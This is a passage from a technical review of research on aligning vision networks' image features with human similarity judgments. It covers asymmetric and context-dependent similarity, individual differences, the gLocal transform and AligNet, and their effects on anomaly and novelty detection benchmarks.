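where f(q) and f(r) are the feature vectors of the query and the reference, and W is a square table of weights. Without any fitting, the model predicted 67.8% of the choices. An earlier method that only stretches or shrinks individual features reached 78.0%. Letting W mix features as well improved the predictions further, and the best version reached 90.3%. As with the linear probes fitted to THINGS, most of the information was already in the features.

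The best version put no restrictions on W, so the similarity of q to r could differ from that of r to q. Suppose there are two features and the rows of W are (1, 0.8) and (0.2, 1). A bird at (1, 0) then has a similarity of 0.8 to a bird at (0, 1), but the second bird has a similarity of 0.2 to the first. Tversky found the same kind of asymmetry in people, who rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

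Attarian and colleagues credit asymmetry for the improvement over their symmetric model, but the way that model built W also prevented any item from having a negative similarity to itself. The unrestricted model dropped both restrictions at once, so some of the gain could come from dropping the second. The 90.3% accuracy is for new comparisons among birds that mostly appeared in training. Accuracy was lower for birds that were not in the training data, although the unrestricted model was still the most accurate.

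If human similarity judgments depend on which item is compared with which, a novelty detector should compare items in the same direction as people do. People judging novelty compare a new item with familiar ones, so the new item should be the query in the formula.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* describes a model of how context changes which of three images people pick as the odd one out. In one example, the images show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The dog looks like the odd one out if the cart and the canoe count as vehicles, but with a picture of a deer as context, people picked the canoe. The model uses the context image to reweight the features before it compares the other three. With features from a version of DINOv2 already tuned to human judgments, accuracy was 57.7%. Refitting the features without context raised it to 59.8%, while adding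 context raised it to 68.7%.

These numbers, however, come from an experiment in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it, which is not really an odd-one-out task. The researchers treated the central image as the context, the two picks as a similar pair, and an unpicked image as the odd one out. A model can therefore succeed by finding the image least like the context, even if context never changes how similar the other images are to one another. The researchers acknowledge that people never judged whether the two picks resembled each other.

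In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgments of medical pathology images and household objects, using rating tasks designed to create different contexts. They then trained vision models on these judgments, and the models' performance differed widely between contexts. Their conference abstract gives no figures, but the finding suggests that a training set can reflect the setting in which people made the judgments.

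### Differences between people

People also judge similarity differently when the images and instructions are the same. *MM-MDS*, which describes a collection of similarity ratings, gives the example of teddy bears. One person may sort them mainly by colour, another by posture, and some may ignore whether a bear is wearing clothes. Pooling the ratings combines these features into one space, which may be richer than any one person's.

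Pooling people's judgments can also create a cycle of preferences that no individual has. Suppose three people rank images A, B and C by similarity to a reference, and their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. Each person is consistent, but no distance can match all three majorities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) suggests that differences of this kind may explain apparent inconsistency in a dataset of judgments about distorted images. The dataset doesn't record which answers came from the same person, so nobody can check this directly.

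*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured personal differences using data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. DreamSim's similarities correlated with each person's at 0.245 on average. Chong and colleagues then fitted a separate set of weights for DreamSim's 1,792 features to each person's judgments of 80 photographs and tested them on the other 20. The average correlation rose to 0.314, with an improvement for all eight people. Some of that gain may come from fitting the weights to the task rather than to the person. But people who arranged the photographs alike also had similar personalised models, so the weights did capture some individual differences.

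*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compares a personal model with a population model fitted to the same task. In an odd-one-out task with faces, the population model predicted 58.8% of a new person's choices. A personal model that used 20 of that person's judgments predicted 65.0% of the rest. The improvement was nearly as large for faces that appeared in neither the data used to fit the population model nor the person's 20 judgments.

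Higashi found that individual differences in judgments of faces could generally be explained by assuming that everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different positive weights. For artworks, however, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population along the main dimension, from abstract to figurative. But these raters were judging how much they liked the art, and liking can reverse in a way that similarity may not. If different weights are enough to explain differences in similarity judgments in general, a single feature space could serve everyone, as long as the detector applies each person's own weights.

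### Choosing an aspect and a population for a novelty score

Suppose the reference set contains only red circles, and the new items are a red square and a blue circle. Anna gives colour a weight of 2 and shape a weight of 1, while Ben does the reverse. Anna's novelty scores are 1 for the square and 2 for the blue circle, and Ben's are 2 and 1. They agree on each item's features and on what counts as normal, but disagree about which item is stranger. Averaging their weights gives both items a score of 1.5, a tie that matches neither person's judgment.

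The problem arises even with only one person judging. Each golden retriever in the park is strange in some respects and ordinary in others, and the tiny screwdriver mentioned earlier is strange only in size. A detector could score each aspect separately, but it would still need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose one horse scores 1 on nine aspects and 5 on the tenth, because it has a third eye, while another scores 1.5 on all ten. Averaging the scores makes the second horse more novel (1.5 against 1.4), but taking the maximum makes the first more novel (5 against 1.5). With a metric like TPIPS, someone also has to name the aspect in advance, and few people would think to ask about the number of eyes.

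The choice of participants matters most when knowledge changes what people notice. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which novices grouped physics problems by their surface features and experts grouped them by the principles needed to solve them. A familiar-looking problem that requires an unusual principle might therefore seem strange only to experts. A novelty detector for medical images would have to follow pathologists' judgments, which online participants could not supply.

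Despite these differences, people agree on similarity well above chance, even without instructions. In the THINGS task, which specifies no aspect, the noise ceiling is about 67%, twice the rate of guessing. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* found significant positive correlations between participants' judgments in 118 of 120 pairs. One participant differed from the rest by arranging the objects by shape instead of category. Some agreement remained within most of the categories tested, although a positive correlation requires only weak agreement. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports that judgments of items from the same category vary between observers.

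People do seem to have a default sense of similarity, and a detector could aim for it. It is less clear that they use the same default when they judge strangeness. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people chose which of two figures was more similar to a standard, and others chose which was more different from it. The two groups sometimes chose the same figure. Across two sets of figures, the correlations between the two kinds of judgment were −0.67 and −0.70, whereas perfectly opposite judgments would give −1. Judging that something is strange is closer to judging difference than similarity, but most alignment data record which things people find alike.

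## Correcting features with human judgments: effects on anomaly detection

If agreeing with people about similarity helps a network detect novelty, making its features more like people's should improve its anomaly detection. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They used the odd-one-out choices from THINGS to correct the features of eight image networks, and ran the same nearest-neighbour detector before and after. Detection generally improved for the four networks trained on images with captions and got worse for the four trained on ImageNet labels.

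### What the human choices correct

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to control how broad categories relate to one another. An ImageNet classifier has to separate tabby cats from raccoons and from other breeds of cat, but it can do this even if it places tabbies closer to raccoons than to other cats. Similarly, training on captions pushes unrelated images apart, but once a group of images is far from all the others, its exact position hardly affects the training loss.

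The table shows the effect in CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network trained on WIT, OpenAI's collection of captioned images. It lists cosine distances (one minus the cosine) for four pairs of THINGS objects, taken from the pairs whose distances the correction changed most. "Naive" and "gLocal" are two versions of the correction.

| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry, scrambled egg | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
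| otter, warthog | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| cat, traffic light | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| handcuff, sugar cube | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.90 |

In the original features, the cat is closer to the traffic light than the otter is to the warthog. The gLocal correction moves all four pairs apart, the unrelated pairs much further than the others. The naive correction also separates the unrelated pairs, but it puts the otter and the warthog in almost the same place. A detector that used the naively corrected features and a reference set of otters would give a warthog a very low anomaly score.

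### The naive, global and gLocal transforms

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared three transforms. Each multiplies an image's features x by a square table of weights W and adds a constant b, so the similarity of images i and j becomes

Sᵢⱼ = (W xᵢ + b) · (W xⱼ + b)

As with the linear probes described earlier, a softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The alignment loss G is the average of −log P over the human choices, where P is the probability of the pair that the person left together. The transforms differ in what they minimise besides G:

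- Naive: G + λ‖W‖²
- Global: G + λ‖W − mI‖²
- gLocal: (1 − α)G + αL + λ‖W − mI‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the penalty's strength. I is the identity matrix, which leaves features unchanged, and m is the average of the diagonal entries of W.

A case with two features shows why the naive penalty destroys neighbourhoods. Suppose the first feature separates animals from tools, and the second separates one breed of dog from another. Fitting the human choices requires a weight of 2 on the first feature. The choices give no information about the second, because random triplets almost never contain two dogs. If the second weight is w, the naive penalty is proportional to 4 + w², which is smallest at w = 0, so the difference between breeds vanishes. The global penalty is proportional to (2 − w)²/2, which is smallest at w = 2. Both features then grow by the same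 factor, so the breeds stay as distinct as before.

The gLocal transform adds a local loss, L, computed on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, a softmax turns its cosine similarities to all the others into shares that add up to 1, with the closest photographs getting the largest shares. L is the cross-entropy between the shares before and after the transform, so it grows when the shares change. For example, with only two other photographs, at cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, the shares are 88% and 12% if the softmax first divides the cosines by 0.1, one of the settings in the study. L is then 0.37 if the transform leaves the cosines unchanged and 1.89 if it swaps them.

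If both cosines instead fall by the same amount, to 0.5 and 0.3, the shares and the loss stay the same. The local loss therefore preserves the order of a photograph's neighbours much better than their distances. A novelty score uses the distances, so a transform could keep the local loss low and still change an unusual photograph's score.

### How many neighbours survive

Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the original CLIP ViT-L features, and checked whether it was still the nearest after each transform. The naive transform kept 12.2% of these neighbours, the global transform 73.7% and the gLocal transform 76.3%. Most of the improvement over the naive transform therefore comes from the penalty that pulls W towards the identity, and the local loss adds a little.

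The gLocal transform, which keeps each image's neighbours, matches human judgments almost as well as the naive transform. On odd-one-out choices about new objects, the WIT version of CLIP ViT-L scored 46.71% with its original features, 60.13% after the naive transform and 60.05% after gLocal. On photographs that people had arranged on a screen, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.363 to 0.732 under both transforms.

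These figures confirm the earlier warning about averages, since two feature spaces can score the same on human similarity judgments even though one keeps about six times as many of the original neighbours. Judging by the neighbours of individual photographs in the study's examples, the naive transform seems to discard everything except the category, while the original and gLocal features still reflect pose, colour and the number of objects.

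### One class against the rest

For the anomaly test, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the standard benchmark described at the start, in which one class is normal and all the others are anomalies. They scored each test image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest training images of the normal class. They repeated the test with each class as the normal one and averaged the AUROC. Using 2, 10 or 20 neighbours instead of five made little difference.

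Five of the ten tests followed this plan exactly. They included CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and "CIFAR-100 coarse", which merges the 100 classes of CIFAR100 into 20 broad ones. The other five tests added a shift, so that the normal test images showed different kinds of thing from the reference images. In "CIFAR-100 shift", three of the five kinds in each broad class supply the reference set, and the other two supply the normal test images. For example, the reference set might contain aquarium fish, flatfish and rays. The detector would then have to classify sharks and trout as normal, and everything that is not a fish as anomalous.

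The table shows the AUROC before and after the gLocal transform. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of captioned images. The last row gives results for a network trained on ImageNet labels.

| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 coarse | CIFAR-100 shift | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (WIT) | 89.44 → 91.19 | 86.47 → 89.29 | 76.27 → 80.33 | 89.65 → 91.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) | 95.14 → 98.16 | 88.50 → 95.83 | 73.69 → 87.11 | 90.16 → 95.19 |
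| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 98.80 → 98.39 | 97.86 → 97.77 | 91.09 → 92.70 | 95.14 → 96.08 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 98.97 → 99.11 | 98.05 → 98.50 | 89.73 → 93.94 | 94.79 → 96.65 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 94.74 → 89.74 | 94.30 → 91.20 | 84.73 → 84.45 | 92.96 → 89.56 |

The gains for the WIT version of ViT-L are large. The transform cut the share of pairs in which it ranked a normal image and an anomaly in the wrong order from 11.5% to 4.2% on CIFAR-100 coarse, and by half on CIFAR-100 shift. Across the four CLIP networks and ten tests, AUROC rose in 35 of 40 comparisons, and the largest of the five drops was 1.3 points.

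Muttenthaler and colleagues also reversed the test, so that one class was anomalous and all the others were normal. This test is harder, and it is closer to everyday novelty because people know many kinds of things. For the WIT version of ViT-L, the transform raised AUROC from 84.91% to 91.30% on CIFAR10 and from 67.08% to 72.24% on CIFAR100. For the LAION-2B version, the gain on CIFAR100 was only 0.6 points.

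### Where the correction fails

Fitting features to human choices can make a novelty detector worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues report "no improvements" for the networks trained on ImageNet labels, but in their detailed results AUROC fell in 35 of 36 comparisons across AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, often by several points. They suggest that ImageNet features may lack the concepts people use to organise objects, so a linear transform has nothing suitable to amplify.

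The gains for CLIP also depend on how well each network did before correction. The uncorrected WIT version of ViT-L did worse than the much smaller ImageNet ResNet-50 on both CIFAR-100 coarse and CIFAR-100 shift. The LAION-400M version, which has the same design, beat the corrected WIT version on both tests without any human similarity judgments. Changing the collection of captioned images therefore helped more than adding the human judgments did.

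On the five tests without a shift, gLocal added an average of 4.0 points for the WIT version of ViT-L and only 0.6 for the LAION-2B version, which was already close to 98%. With a shift, it added 6.1 and 3.1 points respectively. The human choices seem to remain useful even with strong features when a detector has to recognise unfamiliar members of a familiar category.

The naive transform improved anomaly detection for some networks, although the study's abstract states that it impairs performance. It raised the average AUROC from 90.16% to 92.79% for the WIT version of ViT-L and from 89.65% to 90.75% for CLIP ResNet-50, but lowered it from 94.79% to 93.09% for the LAION-2B network. A detector can lose nearly nine tenths of its original nearest neighbours and still do better on this benchmark, presumably because the benchmark mostly requires it to tell one category from another.

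The local loss in gLocal also made little difference. With the WIT version of ViT-L, gLocal averaged 95.19% and the global transform, which omits the local loss, averaged 95.49%. With the LAION-2B version, gLocal averaged 96.65% and the global transform averaged 96.33%.

### Few-shot learning and reversed choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on five images per class. For the WIT version of ViT-L, accuracy averaged 67.71% with the original features, 69.91% after gLocal and only 47.62% after the naive transform. The naive transform did far more harm here than in anomaly detection because several of these tasks require telling similar classes apart. gLocal helped most with broad classes. On one test with 13 broad classes, it raised accuracy from 65.34% to 71.94%. For the two LAION networks, gLocal slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR100 and on a collection of textures,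 where the classes are narrow.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether any extra fitting would help, whatever the data, by repeating the gLocal procedure with deliberately wrong answers. In each triplet, they replaced the human odd one out with one of the other two objects, picked at random. If the triplet was a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and a person had picked the candelabra, the new odd one out was one of the animals, which left the other paired with the candelabra. For all the CLIP networks, the transform fitted to these answers did slightly worse than the original features and much worse than gLocal.

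The control shows that the content of the choices matters. It doesn't show that the choices have to come from people's sense of similarity, since a table of broad categories would also pair the cat with the dog. Triplets made from that table, with no human judgments beyond the categories themselves, would be a stricter comparison.

Muttenthaler and colleagues selected α and λ by how well the transform predicted human choices, without consulting the anomaly results. For the two WIT networks, they chose 0.1 for both settings, which puts nine times as much weight on the alignment loss as on the local loss.

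### Do category labels stand in for strangeness?

This benchmark uses labels to define which images are anomalies. Nobody asked people which images looked strange, so the results tell us about human judgments of novelty only if having a different label is a fair substitute for looking strange.

There is a reasonable case that detecting images from a different category is a fair test of judging novelty as people do. Someone who had just looked through thousands of photographs of horses would find a truck out of place. Category also dominates the choices people make about images in THINGS, so a difference in category is probably a large part of what makes something seem new. The labels follow human categories too. And because the normal and anomalous images come from the same collection, a detector can't score well by picking up differences in resolution or photographic style.

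The case against begins with the observation that these anomalies look normal on their own and differ only in their class, as Park, Seo and Kim (2025) describe them in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*. The ordinary truck among horses, mentioned at the start, is an example.

AUROC also doesn't measure degrees of strangeness. Suppose two detectors score every horse in a test below 2. One gives a deer 3 and a truck 5, and the other gives the deer 5 and the truck 3. Both have an AUROC of 100%, although most people would probably say the truck is less like a horse.

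In the tests with a shift, labels and human reactions may conflict. A person who had seen only aquarium fish, flatfish and rays might find a shark novel, but in the benchmark a shark is labelled normal, and a detector that gives it a high score is penalised. Some of the large gain on CIFAR-100 shift could therefore come from the transform making a detector less sensitive to something people would notice.

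The evaluation is also partly circular. The THINGS choices mostly reflect broad categories, so fitting features to them moves those categories apart, which raises scores on a benchmark built from categories. The improvement is real, and useful for tasks such as detecting trucks in a collection of horses. But the gains from the naive transform suggest that a detector can improve on this benchmark while losing the distinctions it would need to detect an unusual horse.

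In *GeneralAD*, Sträter, Salehi and colleagues (2024) distinguish these tests from "near" anomaly detection, in which normal and anomalous images differ only slightly, as with types of aircraft or car models. They also describe industrial tests, in which the anomaly is a scratch or a missing part in an otherwise normal object. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether their method could tell types of aircraft apart or detect factory defects, and a transform that emphasises broad categories is less obviously useful for such tasks.

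### Does the gain survive stronger features?

No independent group appears to have repeated the gLocal anomaly test. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, whose authors include Muttenthaler, adapts the method to judgments that change with context and cites the earlier gain in anomaly detection, but its own experiments test only predictions of odd-one-out choices. AligNet, a follow-up that retrains whole networks, was evaluated on tests labelled "out-of-distribution", but these measure whether a network classifies unusual images correctly, which it could do without having a usable measure of how unusual they are.

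Newer detectors reach high scores without human similarity judgments. GeneralAD starts from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. It adds noise to the features of normal images to create artificial anomalies, then trains a second network to recognise them. Park and colleagues instead train a "student" network to copy DINOv2's outputs on normal images. The student makes larger errors on images unlike those it trained on, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. In Park and colleagues' comparison, both methods reach 99.3% on CIFAR10 with one class treated as normal, and a plain nearest-neighbour detector reaches 97.7%.

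CLIP with LAION-2B features scored 98.97% on the same CIFAR10 test before the gLocal transform and 99.11% after it. These scores are so close to 100% that the test can no longer show whether human judgments help. Tests with several normal classes leave more room for improvement. When half the CIFAR10 classes count as normal, Park and colleagues report 92.1% for nearest neighbours and 97.8% for their own detector. The obvious next experiment is to apply a gLocal transform to DINOv2 features and run these harder tests.

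Some current detectors still learn only from the normal images, without a pretrained network. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) applies the one-class test to detectors that learn to reconstruct normal images and flag those they reconstruct badly. Its own method scores between 60% and 76% on airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of a detector's success on this test. Ryser, Sutter and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection by Context Contrasting*, regard a large pretrained network as a special case of outlier exposure, which means giving a detector examples from outside the normal class. CLIP was almost certainly trained on many images of trucks, so a truck among horses is new only relative to the reference set.

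Detection also depends on how the network was pretrained. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) reports that nearest-neighbour detection works worse with features from a masked autoencoder than with those from DINO, even on an easy set of ten animals. Masked autoencoders also had the lowest correlations with human similarity judgments in the survey by Takahashi and colleagues. The two findings fit the idea that human-like features help detection, but the networks differ in many other ways.

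### Changing the rule instead of the features

Even with better features, a designer still has to choose how a detector combines distances. Park and colleagues use two students based on DINOv2, one for small defects and one for the meaning of the whole image. With half the classes treated as normal, the defect student alone scored 71.02% on CIFAR10 and 99.64% on a set of industrial products. The best version of the whole-image student alone scored 97.71% and 96.58%. Changing the rule for combining distances changed the CIFAR10 score by almost 27 points, far more than the gLocal transform did for any network.

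Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a rule based on diversity. They count an item as novel if adding it to a class makes the class more varied. The version of their diversity measure that they use for single classes is

V = N² / Σ cos²(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where N is the number of items and the sum runs over all pairs, including each item with itself. V is 1 if all N items are identical and N if they are all at right angles, so it works like a count of distinct items. The novelty of a new item is the logarithm of V after adding it, minus the logarithm of V before.

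With the invented vectors introduced at the start, a class containing the cat and the dog has a V of 1.04, equivalent to barely more than one distinct item. Adding the candelabra raises V to 1.62, so its novelty is 0.44. Adding the wolf, which lies between the cat and the dog, lowers V to 1.03, so its novelty is −0.01. The Vendi score depends on the whole class, whereas a nearest-neighbour score uses only a few reference items and can never be negative.

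In practice, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class, which makes the calculation fast. They weight the novelty for each class by the probability that a trained classifier gives that class, and sometimes subtract a score for the whole dataset. They report that the method often beats earlier detectors and still works with 1% of the training data. Their tests use classifiers trained on many labelled classes and take the anomalies mostly from other datasets, so the results can't be compared with those from tests of one class against the rest. But the rule needs only cosines, so it would work with human-aligned features.

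Taking anomalies from other datasets creates a problem of its own when engineers use some of them to tune a detector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on normal images together with half the images from an anomaly dataset, then tested them on the other half. They compared this with fitting on different anomaly datasets, so that the test anomalies came from a source the detector had never seen. Their untuned detector used only distances to the normal classes, and the fitted one was a linear map of the features:

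| Detector | Normal images: ImageNet (AUROC, %) | Normal images: CIFAR100 (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning on anomalies | 89.13 | 80.84 |
| Linear map, same anomaly dataset | 98.91 | 94.51 |
| Linear map, unseen anomaly dataset | 91.65 | 74.70 |

About three quarters of the apparent gain on ImageNet came from recognising the anomaly dataset. On CIFAR100, fitting made the detector worse at finding anomalies from new sources. The gLocal transform is also a linear map, but Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted it to human choices about everyday objects, not to anomalies, so its gains can't come from learning what the test anomalies look like.

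## Fine-tuning whole networks on human similarity judgments

A linear map such as gLocal can only stretch and mix the features a network already has, which may be why it failed on networks trained with ImageNet labels. Retraining all the weights could produce new features, but the THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photographs. Large networks trained directly on these choices soon overfit the photographs and forget earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*.

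*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes a way round the shortage. Its method, AligNet, uses the human choices to correct one network, then uses that network instead of people to label millions of new triplets.

### How AligNet works

The method has four steps:

1. Take SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on captioned images, and fit a linear transform of its features to the THINGS choices. This network is the teacher. The transform raises its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
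2. Run the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and sort them into 500 clusters of similar images.
3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, record the probability that the teacher gives to each of the three possible pairs.
4. Retrain other networks, the students, until their probabilities match the teacher's. A penalty discourages their weights from moving far from their starting values.

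The teacher's transform resembles gLocal without the local loss, but it learns from probabilities instead of single choices. A recorded choice shows which object someone picked but not how close the decision was, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fitted VICE to the THINGS choices and used its estimates of how people's choices would be split among the objects in each triplet.

Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. For each triplet, the student's loss is

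L = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the pairs 67%, 24% and 9%. A student that gives each pair one third has a loss of about 0.27. Another student gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, so it picks the same odd one out as the teacher, but its loss is about 0.71. The loss penalises unwarranted confidence as well as wrong answers.

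### Why it changes broad categories most

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues designed AligNet mainly to correct how networks relate broad categories to one another, which was also the main aim of gLocal. In one network trained on ImageNet labels, images of lizards lay close to images of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning with AligNet, they lay closer to images of other animals.

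Both the human data and the sampling favour such corrections. The human choices in THINGS mostly reflect broad categories, and sampling from the clusters produces triplets in which two images are clearly closer to each other than to the third. When the researchers drew triplets at random instead, the students did consistently worse at learning classes from one example. Using ImageNet classes instead of the clusters worked equally well.

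The supplement gives statistical estimates of how distances changed in ViT-B, a mid-sized network trained on ImageNet labels. The changes below are in standard deviations, and the examples come from Lampinen and Greff:

| Relation between two images | Example | Change in relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow class | two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | poodle, golden retriever | −1.51 |
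| Same broad category | owl, poodle | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | owl, truck | +0.40 |

The change in the last row should help a novelty detector, because a truck should end up further from a reference set of animals. The first row is more worrying, because if all golden retrievers move closer together, an unusual one may move closer to the rest as well.

### Levels, a test at three degrees of abstraction

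Existing collections of judgments did not separate broad comparisons from narrow ones, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels. They had 473 people pick the odd one out from triplets of ImageNet photographs, with five people answering each triplet. A coarse triplet shows images from three different categories, a fine triplet shows three images from the same category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two images from one category and one from another. People took longest on coarse triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds, compared with 3.07 for fine triplets and 2.04 for class-boundary triplets.

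The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a network picked the same image as most of the five people, before and after AligNet:

| Network | Original training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
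| SigLIP | matching captions | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1 | images alone | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| People | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before tuning, the two networks trained on ImageNet labels did well at class boundaries but scored barely above chance on coarse triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model that has since been superseded, scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets when the researchers asked it directly.

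The tuned networks score 65.7% to 68.6% on coarse triplets, above the 61.9% for people, because the two scores are calculated differently. A network's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority of all five people. For the human score, the researchers hold out one person at a time and compare that person's answer with the majority of the other four. If four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat, a network that picks the starfish scores 100%. The human score is 80%, because each of the four who picked the starfish matches the majority of the others and the fifth person doesn't.

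Even a perfect model would sometimes fail to match the majority of five people, because five is a small sample. If the whole population would split 50%, 30% and 20% over the images in a triplet, a model that always chose the most popular image would match the majority of five random people about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. One person would match the majority of four others only about 40% of the time. The tuned networks therefore predict a group's answer better than a typical individual does, but 61.9% is not the highest accuracy they could reach, and they may still be well short of that maximum.

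### How much comes from people

The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* includes a control that separates the human choices from the rest of the procedure. The researchers repeated the distillation with the original SigLIP teacher, which had never seen the THINGS choices. The scores on Levels were:

| Network and triplets | Original (%) | Uncorrected teacher (%) | AligNet (%) |
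|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, coarse | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ViT-B, fine | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| DINOv2, coarse | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2, fine | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |

For ViT-B, copying a stronger network accounts for about two thirds of the coarse gain and four fifths of the fine gain. DINOv2 was already better than the uncorrected teacher, so copying the teacher made it worse, and its whole improvement depends on the human choices.

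The results on fine distinctions surprised the researchers, since THINGS contains so little information about differences within a category. They suggest that the teacher's local structure combines well with people's broad structure. Other data suggest a limited effect. On older ratings of similarity within single categories, such as fruits or furniture, the tuned networks' average correlation with people was between 0.45 and 0.52, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for ratings across categories. AligNet improved on the original networks for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables.

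A further experiment tested the changes within narrow classes. The researchers chose 200 pairs of same-class images whose similarity differed most between the ViT-B tuned by AligNet and the ViT-B tuned by the uncorrected teacher. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with the other network's. Every participant gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together.

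This strongly supports AligNet as a measure of what pictures are about. However, people were instructed to ignore superficial visual features, and the uncorrected version seemed to separate pictures by such features, including colour and style. A detector that used AligNet's features could overlook a black-and-white photograph of a golf cart in a folder of colour ones, even though a person looking through the folder might well find it unusual.

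### Matching people's hesitation

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also tested whether a network is uncertain about the same comparisons as people, using response time as a sign of human uncertainty. They measured the network's uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the three pairs, which is highest when all three are equal.

Before tuning, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.18 on coarse triplets. The Nature paper reports that it was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every network afterwards, though a passage in the supplement gives a figure closer to 0.4. Correlations also rose on fine and class-boundary triplets. The human measure is itself rough, since response times on coarse triplets correlated at only 0.33 with how much the five people disagreed.

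This partly answers the earlier concern that networks rank distances more accurately than they estimate their size. AligNet improves both, at least when it compares ordinary objects from different categories. But neither response times nor odd-one-out choices show how far an unusual item should be from ordinary ones.

### Better classification, but no novelty test

AligNet also improved several kinds of classification. In the main tests, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features:

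- With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a collection of pet photographs, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.
- On BREEDS, a benchmark that trains and tests on different subtypes, accuracy rose for every network on all four datasets. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, for example, and then have to recognise poodles.
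- On ImageNet-A, the difficult natural photographs mentioned earlier, accuracy rose for every network in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The human choices explain only part of the gain. In the one-shot tests, training with the uncorrected teacher produced most of it, and correcting the teacher added a small but statistically significant improvement. A network trained from random weights on AligNet's triplets came close to the pretrained networks on BREEDS, which suggests that the broad grouping learned from the triplets helps on BREEDS. But it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per class, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size.

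Stronger networks also gained less from fine-tuning. SigLIP2, a more recent version of SigLIP, still improved in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect was negligible or harmful on difficult variants of ImageNet. The gains from gLocal similarly shrank when the original features were already good.

None of these tests measured how well the networks detect novelty. In the supplement, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues list results for "out-of-distribution detection", but these are classification accuracies on six alternative test sets for ImageNet, including sketches, corrupted photographs and ImageNet-A. The tuned networks are public, so anyone could run the same nearest-neighbour test on them as on gLocal.

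### Retraining on judgments of appearance

Which human judgments a network is tuned on matters as much as whether it is tuned on them at all. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* (2024), Sundaram, Fu and colleagues tuned several networks on NIGHTS, the set of image triplets used to train DreamSim, and tested them on a wide range of other tasks.

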